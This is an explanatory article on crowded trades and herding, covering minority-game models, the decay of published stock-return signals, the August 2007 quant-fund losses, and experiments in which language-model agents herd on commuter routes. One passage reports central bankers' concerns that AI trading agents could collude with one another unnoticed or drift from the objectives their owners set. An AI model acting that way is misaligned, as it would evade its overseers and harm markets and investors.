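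In the Monday example, suppose each speculator must spend 5 on research before she can trade. The eleventh to enter gains 5 from trading, which just covers her research, and a twelfth would gain only 4. Entry therefore stops at 11, which leaves a surplus of five buyers. Everyone who did the research can see this surplus, but another speculator couldn't recover the cost of research by entering to reduce it.

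The minority-game market is consistent with this when speculators earn a reward, ε, for not trading. De Martino and Marsili find that H divided by the number of news items is roughly ε². The square root of that ratio is the typical size of a table's average gain or loss, so the remaining patterns are worth about as much to a speculator as the reward for not trading. In the version where speculators must trade, H can reach zero because they pay nothing for information and cannot leave when they lose. Grossman and Stiglitz's argument rules out that outcome for traders who have a choice. But their argument concerns where a market can settle, and the crashes show that adaptive speculators may keep overshooting that point.

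### What happened to published patterns

Researchers can test these ideas on share prices because academics have published hundreds of profitable patterns on known dates. A typical paper reports that a company characteristic, such as a recent rise in share price, helps predict the company's later returns. Finance researchers call such a characteristic a return predictor, an anomaly or a signal. To measure its value, they buy the fifth of shares that rank highest on it and bet against the fifth that rank lowest. The signal's return is the difference between the two groups' returns.

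In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), McLean and Pontiff tracked 97 signals from 80 studies. Average returns were 0.582 percent a month during the period each original study covered, 0.402 percent between the end of that period and publication, and 0.264 percent after publication. Comparing each signal with its own earlier record, McLean and Pontiff estimated that returns were 26 percent lower in the second period than in the first, and 58 percent lower in the third than in the first.

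The middle period, which lasted almost five years on average, can be used to separate two explanations for the decline. Researchers who try many characteristics will find some that worked only by luck. A lucky signal should fail as soon as the original data end, whether or not anyone publishes it. If the signal was real and readers of the paper trade on it, most of the decline should come after publication. Some traders may have seen the paper early, so the 26 percent decline is an upper limit on the effect of luck and other statistical bias. The further 32-point decline is a lower limit on the effect of trading by people who learned of the signal from the research.

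Falling trading costs over the same decades could have produced a similar decline. McLean and Pontiff therefore also compared published and unpublished signals within the same month. The decline after publication was still 53 percent.

They also found evidence of the trading itself. After publication, trading volume rose in the shares that a signal selects, and investors bet more heavily against the shares it ranks low. The signal's returns moved more closely with those of other published signals and less with those of unpublished ones, as they would if the same investors were using many published signals together. This overlap becomes dangerous when funds with similar holdings have to sell at the same time. Returns fell less for signals that rely on shares that are risky or expensive to trade, which fits Grossman and Stiglitz's argument that traders leave a pattern alone when removing it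 costs too much.

Jacobs and Müller (2018), in *Anomalies across the globe*, tested 241 signals in 39 stock markets. In the United States, returns fell by 62 percent after publication, close to McLean and Pontiff's figure. None of the other 38 markets showed a reliable decline. In the major foreign markets, the signals continued to earn about two thirds of their original American returns, whereas flukes of American data should have failed there from the start. Jacobs and Müller conclude that the signals were mostly real, that trading reduced their returns in the United States, and that barriers to investing preserved those returns elsewhere. In terms of the model, too few speculators had entered the foreign markets to eliminate the patterns.

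They also attribute most of the American decline before publication to trading, whereas McLean and Pontiff allow that luck may explain it. But Jacobs and Müller cite a study by Linnainmaa and Roberts of 36 signals based on company accounts, whose returns were about 60 percent lower before and after the period covered by the original data than during it. Readers could not have traded on a paper decades before it existed, so luck looks like the better explanation for those signals.

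*Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) uses the speed of the decline in returns to separate publication bias from a real fall in expected returns. Returns were down by about 25 percent three years after the original data ended, 40 percent after five years and 50 percent after ten. A signal that had looked profitable only by luck would have failed within months, so the slower part of the decline must have another cause. The paper attributes only about 12 of the 50 points to publication bias and the other 38 to the fall in expected returns.

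That fall may not have come from traders reading journals. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022) found that signals lost about half their returns whatever theory their discoverers had proposed. This counts against the view that some signals' returns are a fair reward for risk, because investors would have no reason to compete such a reward away. The paper also found a large drop after 2004, when computers had made trading faster and cheaper. Unpublished signals found by a mechanical search of the data faded about as much as published ones, so traders may well have found such patterns themselves. The evidence that trading weakens patterns is therefore stronger than the evidence that publication prompts the trading.

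Newer signals seem to lose more of their risk-adjusted performance. According to *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, the loss grows by five percentage points with each later year of publication. The trend fits both explanations, since investors now put more money into strategies based on new research and researchers search the data harder.

By 2026, little was left in the shares that large investors can easily trade. Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, examined about 200 published signals, measuring returns in basis points (hundredths of a percent) a month:

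| Median return of the signals | Up to 2005 | Since 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| All shares | 48 | 19 |
| Larger shares only | 26 | 7 |

Even modest trading costs would eliminate the last figure. The signals' results since 2006 in the shares of larger companies also varied hardly more than those of worthless signals would by chance. After allowing for this, Chen and Welch cut their estimate of the best signal's return from 66 basis points to 6. Most of what remains is in the shares of very small companies, which are expensive to trade.

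Their figures cover signals used one at a time, as the original papers described them. They note that machine-learning methods that combine many signals seem to recover some of the returns, and they did not test strategies based on private data. The 7 basis points therefore measure the return left in published patterns, not how quickly traders use up the returns from patterns that AI systems find.

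### Better prices or wasted effort

Removing a price pattern is a success when it saves other people more money than it costs. In the Monday example, where research costs each speculator 5, 11 speculators reduce the firms' losses from 256 to 80. The speculators just cover their own costs, so everyone's combined loss, including research, also falls to 80. The speculators would rather have kept the pattern, but the firms now trade at better prices.

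In this example, too few speculators enter. If 13 traded instead of 11, the combined loss would fall to 74, but the extra two have no reason to enter because most of the benefit would go to the firms. Much of the remaining cost is duplicated research, since all 11 pay to learn the same fact. Once one researcher publishes that fact, speculators no longer have to pay to learn it, and they will trade until the pattern is almost gone. This is a good reason to welcome the decline that McLean and Pontiff measured.

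The same trading becomes wasteful when speculators keep entering after the pattern has gone. When more than 27 of them sell on Mondays, they reverse the original surplus so far that the combined loss, including research, is higher than if none had entered. This waste would not show up in H if the crowd bought on some Mondays and sold on others, as in the crowded phase.

Trading on a fluke is wasteful from the start. Suppose buyers and sellers actually balance on Mondays, and the 16 extra buyers in the old records were there by chance. The same 11 speculators would then create a surplus of 11 sellers. They would lose 121 on their trades, spend 55 on research, and make the price wrong.

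## Crowded trades and AI investors

In the Monday example, traders profit by selling while others buy, because the surplus of buyers raises the price only temporarily. But a price can also keep rising because each rise attracts new buyers, and then traders profit by buying before others do. These buyers strengthen the trend they exploit, and the losses come when they sell at the same time.

Suppose a share costs 100, every purchase raises the price by 1 and every sale lowers it by 1. Ten traders buy one share each, the first at 101 and the last at 110. They now have a combined paper profit of 45, and anyone who studied the price so far would conclude that buying this share always makes money. The traders then sell in the same order. The first gets 109 and makes 8, the fifth breaks even, and the tenth, who paid 110, gets 100. Together they lose 10. They could have collected their paper profit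 only if other people had been willing to buy the shares at 110.

### Minority and majority games

A trader who buys now pays a price that already reflects everyone else's current buying. She gains only if the price rises afterwards, so her profit depends on whether buyers outnumber sellers in the next round. According to *Anomalous fluctuations in Minority Games and related multi-agent models of financial markets*, her expectations for that round determine which game she is playing. A *contrarian* expects a rise to reverse, so she wants to sell when most others are buying, as in the minority game. A *trend-follower* expects the rise to continue, so she wants to buy along with the others and is playing a *majority game*, in which the larger side wins. If D is again the number of buyers minus the number of sellers, a buyer's payoff is −D in the minority game and +D in the majority game.

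Trend-followers can make their own forecast come true for a time, because buying after one price rise causes another. *Heuristics in experiments with infinitely large strategy spaces* (2020) points out that rewarding traders for being in the minority keeps trends from developing, so the minority game is a poor model of a bubble. In *The $-Game*, Andersen and Sornette (2003) instead based the payoff on the price change that follows a trade. The best strategies then switched between joining the minority and joining the majority.

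Each of the ten traders would like to buy alone, since other buyers raise the price she pays. Once she holds the share, she is in a majority game, because she wants as many people as possible to buy after her. Selling is a crowding game, because she wants to be alone again when she sells.

*Generalized minority games with adaptive trend-followers and contrarians* models a market in which trend-following is profitable near equilibrium and contrarian trading is profitable far from it. As the threshold between these two conditions changes, the simulated market shifts smoothly from being dominated by contrarians to being dominated by trend-followers.

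### August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable hedge funds (private investment funds, mostly for institutions and wealthy clients) suffered unprecedented losses. Press reports soon put their losses for the month at 5 to 30 percent. Almost all the funds in trouble were *quantitative*, meaning they used computer models to choose trades.

Most of the hardest-hit funds were also *market-neutral*. They bought shares that their models rated highly and sold short an equal value of shares that their models rated poorly. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. If the whole market falls, such a fund should gain on its short positions roughly what it loses on the shares it owns.

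Khandani and Lo (2007) could not see the funds' positions, so in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* they simulated a simple market-neutral strategy and used its results to infer what similar funds had gone through. Every day the strategy buys shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better, in proportion to the difference. This contrarian strategy earns money when the previous day's price moves partly reverse and loses money when they continue.

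The strategy's average daily return before trading costs fell from 1.38 percent in 1995 to 0.57 percent in 1998 and 0.13 percent in 2007, while far more money went into funds of this type. In the minority-game market, speculators who can leave do so when a pattern stops being profitable. Khandani and Lo think that many funds instead borrowed more to keep up the returns their investors expected. They measure this borrowing by *leverage*, the total value of a fund's bought and short positions divided by its own capital. To match the 1998 return of a fund with leverage of 2 to 1, a fund would have needed leverage of almost 8 to 1 in 2006 and almost 9 to 1 in 2007.

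The table shows the week's simulated returns in percent, with the S&P 500 index of large American companies for comparison. The last row is the sum of the daily figures.

| August 2007 | Strategy at 2 to 1 | Strategy at 8 to 1 | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | 0.50 | 2.01 | 2.42 |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16 | −4.64 | 0.62 |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83 | −11.33 | 1.44 |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86 | −11.43 | −2.95 |
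| Friday 10 | 5.92 | 23.67 | 0.04 |
| Whole week | −0.43 | −1.72 | 1.57 |

A fund that did nothing all week would have finished close to where it started. A fund that closed all its positions on Thursday evening would have been down 25 percent and missed the rebound. One that halved its positions on Wednesday evening would have lost less on Thursday but finished the week down about 8 percent. Still, cutting positions was a reasonable precaution for a fund that did not know when the losses would stop, and lenders may have forced some funds to do it.

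In Khandani and Lo's *unwind hypothesis*, one or more large market-neutral funds closed their positions quickly, perhaps because the owner needed cash after unrelated losses on American mortgage debt. Selling the shares they held lowered the prices of those shares, and buying back the shares they had shorted raised the prices of those. Every fund with similar positions lost money on both. Some then reached limits set by their lenders or their own risk rules and cut their positions too, which moved prices further in the same direction.

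The funds had similar positions because their models learned the same well-known patterns from the same price history. Many also used the same commercial software to measure risk. This was herding by common response. One fund's sales could hurt the others even if no fund knew what another held, because the losses spread through prices.

Several facts support the hypothesis. The overall market rose on the Tuesday and Wednesday, so the sellers were probably not funds that simply own shares. Losses were heaviest in the shares of mid-sized companies. Large market-neutral funds have most reason to trade these, because the smallest companies' shares are hard to trade in bulk and the strategy earns little on the largest. Friday's rebound is the strongest evidence, because if the funds' methods had stopped working for good, there would have been no reason for prices to recover.

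The strategy also had no comparable losses in August 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was collapsing from bond losses. Khandani and Lo suggest that the difference arose because, by 2007, more investors traded both shares and debt, more money followed these share strategies, and the funds had borrowed more. Two episodes are too few to tell how much each change mattered.

The same researchers looked at individual trades in a second paper, Khandani and Lo (2008), also titled *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*. They ranked shares by five signals that quantitative funds commonly use, such as recent price gains and a company's accounting value relative to its market value. They then measured how much of each day's variation in trading volume across shares could be explained by these rankings. The figure stayed at or below 5 percent in the first half of 2007 but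 exceeded 10 percent in early August. People were trading unusually heavily in the shares that such funds would hold or short.

Their simulations point to a short burst of selling on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August, from the market's opening until 1 p.m. They also suggest that from 8 August, traders who normally buy whatever others are selling withdrew some of their money. Contrarian funds ordinarily do some of this buying themselves, which steadies the market. In August 2007 they became sellers, and fewer traders than usual were willing to take the other side of their trades.

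Khandani and Lo call their hypotheses tentative because all their evidence is indirect. In their first paper they wrote that some people in the industry already knew what had happened, but a year later they doubted that even those directly involved had seen the whole picture. The rebound is good evidence that temporary selling pressure moved the prices, but who sold first and why is still a guess.

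### The losses of 2025 and 2026

Quantitative funds that bought and shorted American shares had another bad spell from June to late July 2025. They lost 4.2 percent, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate cited in MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025's Quant Fund Wobble* (2025), while the market rose about 8 percent. This time the losses came in a long run of small daily declines rather than a sudden plunge.

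Shares that many investors had shorted rose. Short sellers have to buy shares back to close their positions, so when many do this together they push the price up against themselves. Goldman Sachs told clients in July that quantitative hedge funds were suffering as they tried to leave crowded trades, especially short positions, according to Reuters' *Quantitative hedge funds on track for worst month in five years* (2025). The funds recovered half of their July losses in the last days of the month and ended it down 2 percent, according to Reuters' *How hedge funds performed in turbulent July* (2025).

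MSCI, a company that sells indexes and measures of crowding, found another sign of an exit. When many funds trade on the same signal, shares that rank very high or very low on it tend to move together, and during these weeks they moved together less. But MSCI had no data on the funds' holdings either, and it attributes only part of the losses to crowding. The rally favoured risky and unprofitable companies, so it would have hurt a fund that shorted them even if no other fund had.

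A year later, trend-trading funds lost a quarter of their gains for 2026 in about two weeks. In *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August*, Mackenzie and Cooper again cite a Goldman Sachs note and mention crowded trades.

### Two kinds of AI herding

Central bankers worry that AI systems could make such episodes larger. In a May 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, discussed two ways in which firms' use of AI could threaten financial stability (Hall, 2024). According to Global Trading's report on the speech, also titled *Monsters in the deep?*, he was concerned about "deep trading agents", which act partly on their own and which traders may not fully understand. These agents might amplify an external shock or collude with one another unnoticed, though only the first danger is close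 to herding.

Hall later told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at present, though herding was among the risks it was watching (Les Commons of the news service MNI, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in *Agents of change* (2026) that AI agents could make markets more volatile in a crisis if they herd by responding alike to the same prompts or triggers. She added that the danger grows if agents' objectives drift from those their owners gave them. The Bank is running simulations with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, to find out which design features lead agents to herd.

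Breeden's warning concerns the future. She also cited a review by people who work in the markets, saying that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for less risky tasks such as research. But investors can act alike without letting an AI system trade for them. In a survey of 938 American investors in March 2026, 62 percent said they used AI tools for investment decisions, although only 22 percent used them to help with decisions about their portfolios.

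In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, US Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) tested the other kind of herding, in which investors copy one another. They repeated classic laboratory studies of investment decisions with language models in place of people. Participants in these studies have private information about an investment and can also see what the market is doing. The models relied mainly on their private information and followed the market less than people had. Hansen and Lee conclude that AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles driven by herding.

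The result depended on the instructions. When Hansen and Lee explicitly told the models to maximise profit, the models could be made to herd when following others was the best choice, as it can be in an information cascade. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a set of comments on the study, Liu notes that AI could increase or reduce herding, since programs may lack some human biases and reproduce others.

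Breeden's concern still applies despite Hansen and Lee's finding. An investor who trusts her own information does not join a cascade, but such investors will act differently only if their information differs. If a million people ask the same model about the same news, their agents may all reach the same conclusion and sell on the same day, even if none of them copies another.

### A simulated market of AI advisers

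*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) models herding by common response. In its simulation, AI agents manage many clients' savings by trading 20 large American shares. The agents follow simple rules and are not real language models. Companies that supply language models are represented as "providers", each of which influences the views of all its clients' agents. The underlying share returns come from real data for 1990 to 2022, and the agents' trades move prices further.

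Kohli first asks how similar the agents' views are. Let h be the share of the variation in views that is personal to each client, and let c be the share of the rest that is common to all providers. H is the chance that two clients have the same provider. The average correlation between two agents' views is then

r = (1 − h)[c + (1 − c)H].

He sets h at 0.4 and takes c = 0.48 from an earlier study of language models. He takes H = 0.66 from chatbot usage in September 2026, when one provider had about 80 percent of the market. These values give r of about 0.49. By the formula for the variance of a total, the average of a very large population with correlation r varies as much as the average of 1/r independent investors, which here is about two.

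If every client had a different provider, H would be zero, but r would still be 0.29 because models from different companies partly agree. The population would then act like about 3.5 independent investors. Kohli treats 0.29 as the lower bound on correlation, and adding more competing providers cannot bring r below it. The bound depends on h, which he chose rather than measured. With h at 0.8 instead of 0.4, the population would act like six investors instead of two.

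His second result concerns automatic selling. Many investment programs sell shares when prices fall or become more volatile, in order to protect the client. Suppose a fall of 1 percent triggers enough selling to lower prices by another κ percent. That fall triggers further selling, which lowers prices by κ² percent, and so on. The total fall is

1 + κ + κ² + … = 1/(1 − κ) percent,

provided that κ is below 1. The original fall doubles if κ is 0.5 and becomes five times as large if κ is 0.8. If κ reaches 1, the selling never dies out.

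The multiplier matters little in the simulation because each further sale moves prices less than the one before, which limits cascades. Even in a harsher version, in which prices fell in proportion to sales and all agents followed selling rules, Kohli's estimate of κ reached only 0.06, which adds about 6 percent to a fall. Most of the damage came from the first wave of simultaneous selling, not from the feedback.

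He measures that damage by how far the agents cause the whole market to fall over five days, and reports the fall that only the worst 1 percent of cases exceed. That level was 0.62 percent when agents managed 1 percent of the market, 1.41 percent when they managed 5 percent and 2.16 percent when they managed 15 percent.

Having fewer providers did not make these falls larger. An agent that comes to prefer one share usually sells another to pay for it, so even agents with identical views mostly move money between shares. The whole market falls when agents sell shares for cash, which their risk rules make them do in this model. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when volatility passes a target, and 30 percent halve theirs once a client's savings have fallen 15 percent. The next table shows how much various changes altered the market-wide falls when agents managed 5 percent of the market.

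| Change | Effect on market-wide falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant one | 0% (±5) |
| More personal views (h = 0.8) | +6% (±3) |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Capping the agents' trading on busy days | −35% (±4) |
| Varying the settings of the risk rules | −52% (±6) |
| The last three together | −63% (±4) |

Varying the agents' settings spreads out their selling, just as varying the swimmers' tolerances smoothed their reaction to a forecast. Agents with the same volatility target all sell on the same day, but if their targets differ, a rise in volatility makes some sell immediately and others later or not at all.

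Kohli concludes that similar views cause crowding in individual shares instead. His figures are stronger evidence for an effect of similar views in general than for an effect of having few providers. Making views more personal reduced the largest movements of shares relative to the market by 10 to 15 percent. Spreading clients over more providers reduced these movements by 5 percent (±3) when agents made large bets on their views, but by 1 percent (±3) when the bets were small, which is too little to distinguish from no effect. The clear danger of a dominant provider was that its mistakes reached more people. When a false signal misled only the agents of a provider with 80 percent of clients, the market fell by 1.05 percent, compared with 0.19 percent when the signal misled one of ten equal providers.

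Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing a tenth of the market. The agents added 8.6 percentage points to the fall of about 40 percent in early 2020, but made the low point of the 2008 crisis slightly less deep. In a long decline, they sold early and started to buy again before the bottom. Selling rules therefore did the most harm when prices fell quickly, as they did for the funds of August 2007.

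The simulation leaves out traders who would study the agents and trade against them. Such traders might buy when the agents sell too cheaply, as new investors may have done on 10 August 2007, or they might sell before the agents do and make the fall worse. Kohli also cannot check his results against real trades, because AI agents do not yet manage enough money to provide the data.

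## People and AI agents choosing between two roads

Researchers who study crowded trades usually have to guess who traded and why. In a laboratory, they can set the payoffs, record every choice, and give people and language models nearly the same task. The first experiments were with people, who usually coordinated better than one would expect from most of the multi-agent models described so far.

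### People deciding whether to enter

In 1988 Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with a market entry game, the kind Whitehead used to model El Farol. The players could not communicate, yet the number who entered came so close to the market's capacity that he said it looked like magic to a psychologist.

*The minority game* (2007), a review from an economist's perspective, describes a 1998 study by Erev and Rapoport in which the number of entrants quickly reached its equilibrium value. But individual players differed widely, kept changing their choices and did not become steadier with experience. The review points out that the minority game's learning rule predicts this combination of a steady average and lasting swings.

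Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, suspected that the experiments had been too short; Erev and Rapoport's sessions lasted only 20 rounds. Duffy and Hopkins proved that two standard kinds of learner, one using reinforcement and the other a version of fictitious play, should eventually sort themselves into players who always enter and players who never do. To see whether people do this too, they had groups of six play the same game for 100 rounds.

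Staying out paid $8. Entering paid $8 + 2(2.1 − m), where m was the number of entrants, so each entrant got $8.20 if two entered and $6.20 if three did. In an equilibrium without randomness, two players enter and four stay out. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each player enters with probability 0.22. An entrant then expects 1.1 others to enter, for an average total of 2.1, so entering pays $8 on average, the same as staying out.

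Across the nine sessions, the average number of entrants ranged from 1.65 to 2.39, near the two that equilibrium requires. Some players never entered, and one entered 98 percent of the time. How far a group sorted itself depended on what the players knew. In three sessions they learned only their own payoffs, and in three others they also knew the payoff rule and the number of entrants. These six groups moved towards sorting but did not complete it. In the last three sessions, players also saw what each of the others had chosen. Two of those groups sorted perfectly and stayed sorted to the end, one from round 54 and the other from round 85.

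The learning models do not explain this difference, because a player's payoff depends on how many others enter, not on who they are. Seeing names may let a player establish herself as a regular entrant. In one session, three players competed for the two places and earned an average of only $6.20 over ten rounds. After one of them gave up, the group stayed in equilibrium.

*The time scales of the aggregate learning and sorting* (2015) distinguishes the total's approach to capacity, which Kahneman likened to magic, from the sorting of individuals, which is much slower.

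### Commuters in a laboratory

In *Commuters route choice behaviour*, Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007) ran 12 sessions, each with 18 people, mostly students, who chose between a main road and a side road 200 times. The travel time was 6 + 2M on the main road and 12 + 3S on the side road, where M and S were the numbers of people on each. Each person earned 40 minus their travel time. When 12 people take the main road and six take the side road, every trip takes 30, everyone earns 10 and nobody gains by switching.

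The average number of people on the side road was between 5.85 and 6.17 in every session. But the number kept changing from round to round until the end of the session, with a standard deviation of about 1.7. The standard deviation was below 1.98 in all 12 sessions, which is what it would be in the symmetric mixed equilibrium, where everyone takes the main road with probability 0.68. The payoff formula implies that people earned about 9.2 a round on average, compared with 8.8 in the mixed equilibrium and 10 in an equilibrium without randomness. They therefore avoided about a third of the loss that independent random choice would have caused.

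They also changed roads less often than they would have by choosing at random. In a typical round, between four and five of the 18 switched, compared with nearly eight under random choice. The ones who switched most often earned the least.

Selten and colleagues studied when people switched roads. A *direct* responder leaves a road after a bad trip, while a *contrary* responder leaves after a good one because she expects others to crowd in. They classed 44 percent of people as direct and 14 percent as contrary, and the rest showed no strong tendency. Four people never changed roads. Direct and contrary responders react to the same experience in opposite ways, so their moves partly cancel, as those of crowds and anticrowds do in the minority game.

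These differences could have developed during the experiment. Selten and colleagues simulated 18 identical learners who could always take the main road, always take the side road, respond directly or respond contrarily, and who repeated whatever had worked. With suitable starting values, the simulation reproduced the average split, the swings and the mixture of response types. Early luck was enough to make the learners differ, but the researchers thought some of their participants had probably brought such habits with them.

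In half of the sessions, people learned the travel times on both roads, not just the one they had taken. The swings were slightly smaller in those sessions, perhaps because nobody had to try the other road just to learn its travel time. More public information makes agents react alike in many of the models, but it did these people no harm.

Individual habits can also change. *Aligning LLM agents with human learning and adjustment behavior* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes 15 people who chose between an expressway and an ordinary road for 160 rounds. Some switched often and a few strongly preferred one road, but six of the 15 changed their pattern substantially during the experiment.

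### Four messages to fifty agents

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave language models a similar commute. The two roads are identical, and a road used by n of the N commuters takes 20 + 80n/N minutes. The trip takes 60 minutes when the commuters split evenly and 100 when they all take the same road.

The 50 commuters in the main experiment were separate copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, with reasoning before answering turned off. Every day, each agent received the rules, the roads it had taken and its travel times over the last five days, a phrase about how much it disliked delays, and a traffic message. It replied with its choice of road and a one-sentence reason. The agents could not communicate or see what others had chosen.

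Ezaki and colleagues compared four kinds of message. The first said only that there was no traffic report. The second gave the previous day's travel times on both roads. The third was a tip naming the road that had been less crowded. The fourth added a warning to the tip that many drivers were expected to see it and switch, so the road might become congested. They did ten runs of 60 days with each message. The second-to-last column shows how many agents took the road that had been emptier the day before.

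| Message | Average travel time (minutes) | Took the previously emptier road | Changed roads each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 96 | 96% | 99% |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 | 69% | 66% |
| Tip | 64 | 54% | 71% |
| Tip and warning | 95 | 4% | 7% |
| Independent fair coins | 61 | 50% | 50% |

Without a report, the agents moved back and forth together. One run began with 21 agents on one road and 29 on the other, and the next day the numbers were reversed. All 29 on the slower road then switched, while 19 of the other 21 stayed, so 48 agents were on the same road. Each agent could work out from a slow trip that the other road had been fast, and nearly all of them did.

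Publishing the travel times reduced these swings, but it increased them among simpler learners that Ezaki and colleagues ran for comparison. Each learner keeps an estimate of the travel time on both roads and usually takes the one that looks faster. Their trips averaged 61 minutes without the report and 91 with it. Their estimates differ when they learn only from their own trips, but the report pulls all the estimates towards the same two figures, so the learners switch roads together. Whether a public report spreads agents out therefore depends on what they would have done without it.

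### The cost of being unbalanced

If a share p of the commuters takes one road, the average travel time is

p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p)) = 60 + 160(p − ½)².

An even split gives 60 minutes. If each of the N commuters tosses a fair coin to choose a road, p has a variance of 1/(4N), which adds an average of 40/N minutes, or 0.8 minutes for 50 commuters and 2 minutes for 20.

Now let f be the share that takes the road that was emptier the day before. Everyone else takes the other road, so f equals either p or 1 − p, and it is the same distance from one half. Because the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance,

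average travel time = 60 + 160(average f − ½)² + 160(variance of f).

The middle term is the time added by a constant bias, when the agents usually do too much or too little of what the report suggests. The last term is the time added by day-to-day variation in their response. With published travel times, bias added about 6 minutes and variation about 5. With the tip, bias added less than half a minute and variation about 4.

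Both with no report and with the warning, almost all of the roughly 34 extra minutes came from bias. In one population 96 percent took the road that had been empty, compared with 4 percent in the other. These shares are equally far from one half, so the bias was equally large, even though one population changed roads every day and the other hardly moved.

### Why the warned agents stay put

Suppose 47 of the 50 agents are on one road and three are on the other. The crowded road takes 20 + 80 × 47/50 = 95.2 minutes. An agent that switched would be the fourth on the other road, which would then take 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes. The switch would save the agent almost 69 minutes, so this split is far from an equilibrium. In an equilibrium without randomness, 25 agents would take each road.

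An agent on the crowded road would have a reason to stay only if it expected more than 21 of the other 46 agents there to switch at the same time. If exactly 21 switched, the agent would be one of 25 cars on the other road if it joined them and one of 26 on the crowded road if it stayed. But only about 7 percent of agents changed roads on a typical day, and some of those were returning to the crowded road.

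The warning of a rush to the emptier road was a self-defeating forecast, because the agents stayed away and the rush did not happen. The next day that road was still the emptier one, so the agents received the same tip and the same warning. None of the ten populations had escaped this cycle by day 100.

The pattern continued even after agents had slow trips. In groups of 20, which behaved like the groups of 50, warned agents changed roads after only 3 percent of slow trips but after every fast trip, so the few that reached the empty road went straight back to the traffic jam. When Ezaki and colleagues analysed the reasons agents gave in one run, 89 percent mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, and 55 percent mentioned the agent's own slow trips. These reasons fit the explanation, although they may not be what determined the agents' choices.

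Adding the previous day's travel times to the warning reduced the average trip from 95 to 86 minutes, but only 13 percent of agents took the emptier road. Adding the same figures to the bare tip raised the average from 64 to 80 minutes, because too many agents followed it. Agents that ignored a saving of over an hour might not respond much to a road charge, the usual economic remedy for congestion.

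The agents did respond to a different message. In five runs, Ezaki and colleagues replaced the tip and warning with plain travel times after day 30. The next day, at least 96 percent of the agents took the road that had been almost empty, so the jam moved there. Over the following days the swings shrank, and the average travel time for days 36 to 50 was 67 to 74 minutes. In the opposite experiment, the agents received travel times for 30 days and then the tip and warning. On the first day of the new message, no agent in any of the five runs took the recommended road. The jam therefore came from the agents' shared reaction to the current message, not from habits they had built up. Both experiments changed the whole message, so they do not show how removing only the warning would affect an established jam.

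### Other models and instructions

Ezaki and colleagues compared the tip and the warning again with other models and settings. They called a run *frozen* if the busier road carried at least three quarters of the agents on average, at most a fifth changed roads each day, and the same road stayed busier for at least ten days in a row. The table gives averages over five runs for each message.

| Model | Minutes with tip | Minutes with tip and warning | Took emptier road, with tip | Took emptier road, with warning | Frozen runs with warning |
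|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 65 | 94 | 56% | 4% | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 67 | 70 | 69% | 26% | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 62 | 75 | 58% | 21% | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 68 | 78 | 35% | 19% | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning | 92 | 89 | 5% | 7% | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 | 88 | 26% | 13% | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78 | 83 | 24% | 13% | 0 of 5 |

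The warning made agents avoid the emptier road in every case except GPT-6 Luna with medium reasoning, its default setting. Luna's agents already avoided that road almost completely after the bare tip, so the warning could hardly increase avoidance. Their stated reasons suggest that they expected crowding without being warned. In the run that Ezaki and colleagues analysed, 88 percent of the reasons given after the bare tip mentioned other drivers switching or crowding, compared with 61 percent for GPT-5.4 mini.

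Claude and Gemini agents also avoided the recommended road before anyone warned them. The warning increased the time lost to their bias by 11 to 13 minutes but made their behaviour steadier, which saved 5 to 10 minutes, so average travel time rose only slightly.

Reasoning reduced the damage from the warning in GPT-5.4 mini and increased avoidance in Luna. This game has no obvious number of reasoning steps at which to stop, because an agent that expects the others to follow the tip should avoid the road, and one that expects them all to avoid it should follow the tip. Identical agents that stop at the same step end up on the same road, whichever step it is. None of the populations in the table did as well as 50 agents that each tossed their own coin.

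The prompts may have encouraged this kind of second-guessing. Every version told the agents to consider how other drivers might react to the same information, even when there was no report. Ezaki and colleagues did not test a prompt without that instruction, so the size of its effect is unknown. The results also changed with the wording of the warning. With a stronger version, nearly every agent chose one road, and the average was almost 100 minutes. One paraphrase gave results similar to the original's, while another gave an average of 83 minutes and no frozen runs.

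Each of these populations consisted of copies of a single model. A mix of GPT, Claude and Gemini agents might split more evenly between the roads, but the table suggests that mixing would help only to a limited extent, since most of the models tend to make the same choice after a warning.

### Warning only some of the agents

One way to make identical agents behave differently is to tell them different things. Ezaki and colleagues gave the tip and warning to some agents and plain travel times to the rest. In populations of 20, the results were:

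| Agents receiving the warning | Average travel time (minutes) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 71 |
| 5 | 65 |
| 10 | 69 |
| 15 | 80 |
| 20 | 95 |

With 50 agents, the best result was 64 minutes, when 12 of them received the warning.

The explanation is that the two groups err in opposite directions. About 70 percent of agents with plain travel times take the emptier road, which is too many, and about 4 percent of warned agents do, which is far too few. If a fraction x receives the warning and everyone keeps the same habits, the share on the emptier road is

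0.695(1 − x) + 0.038x,

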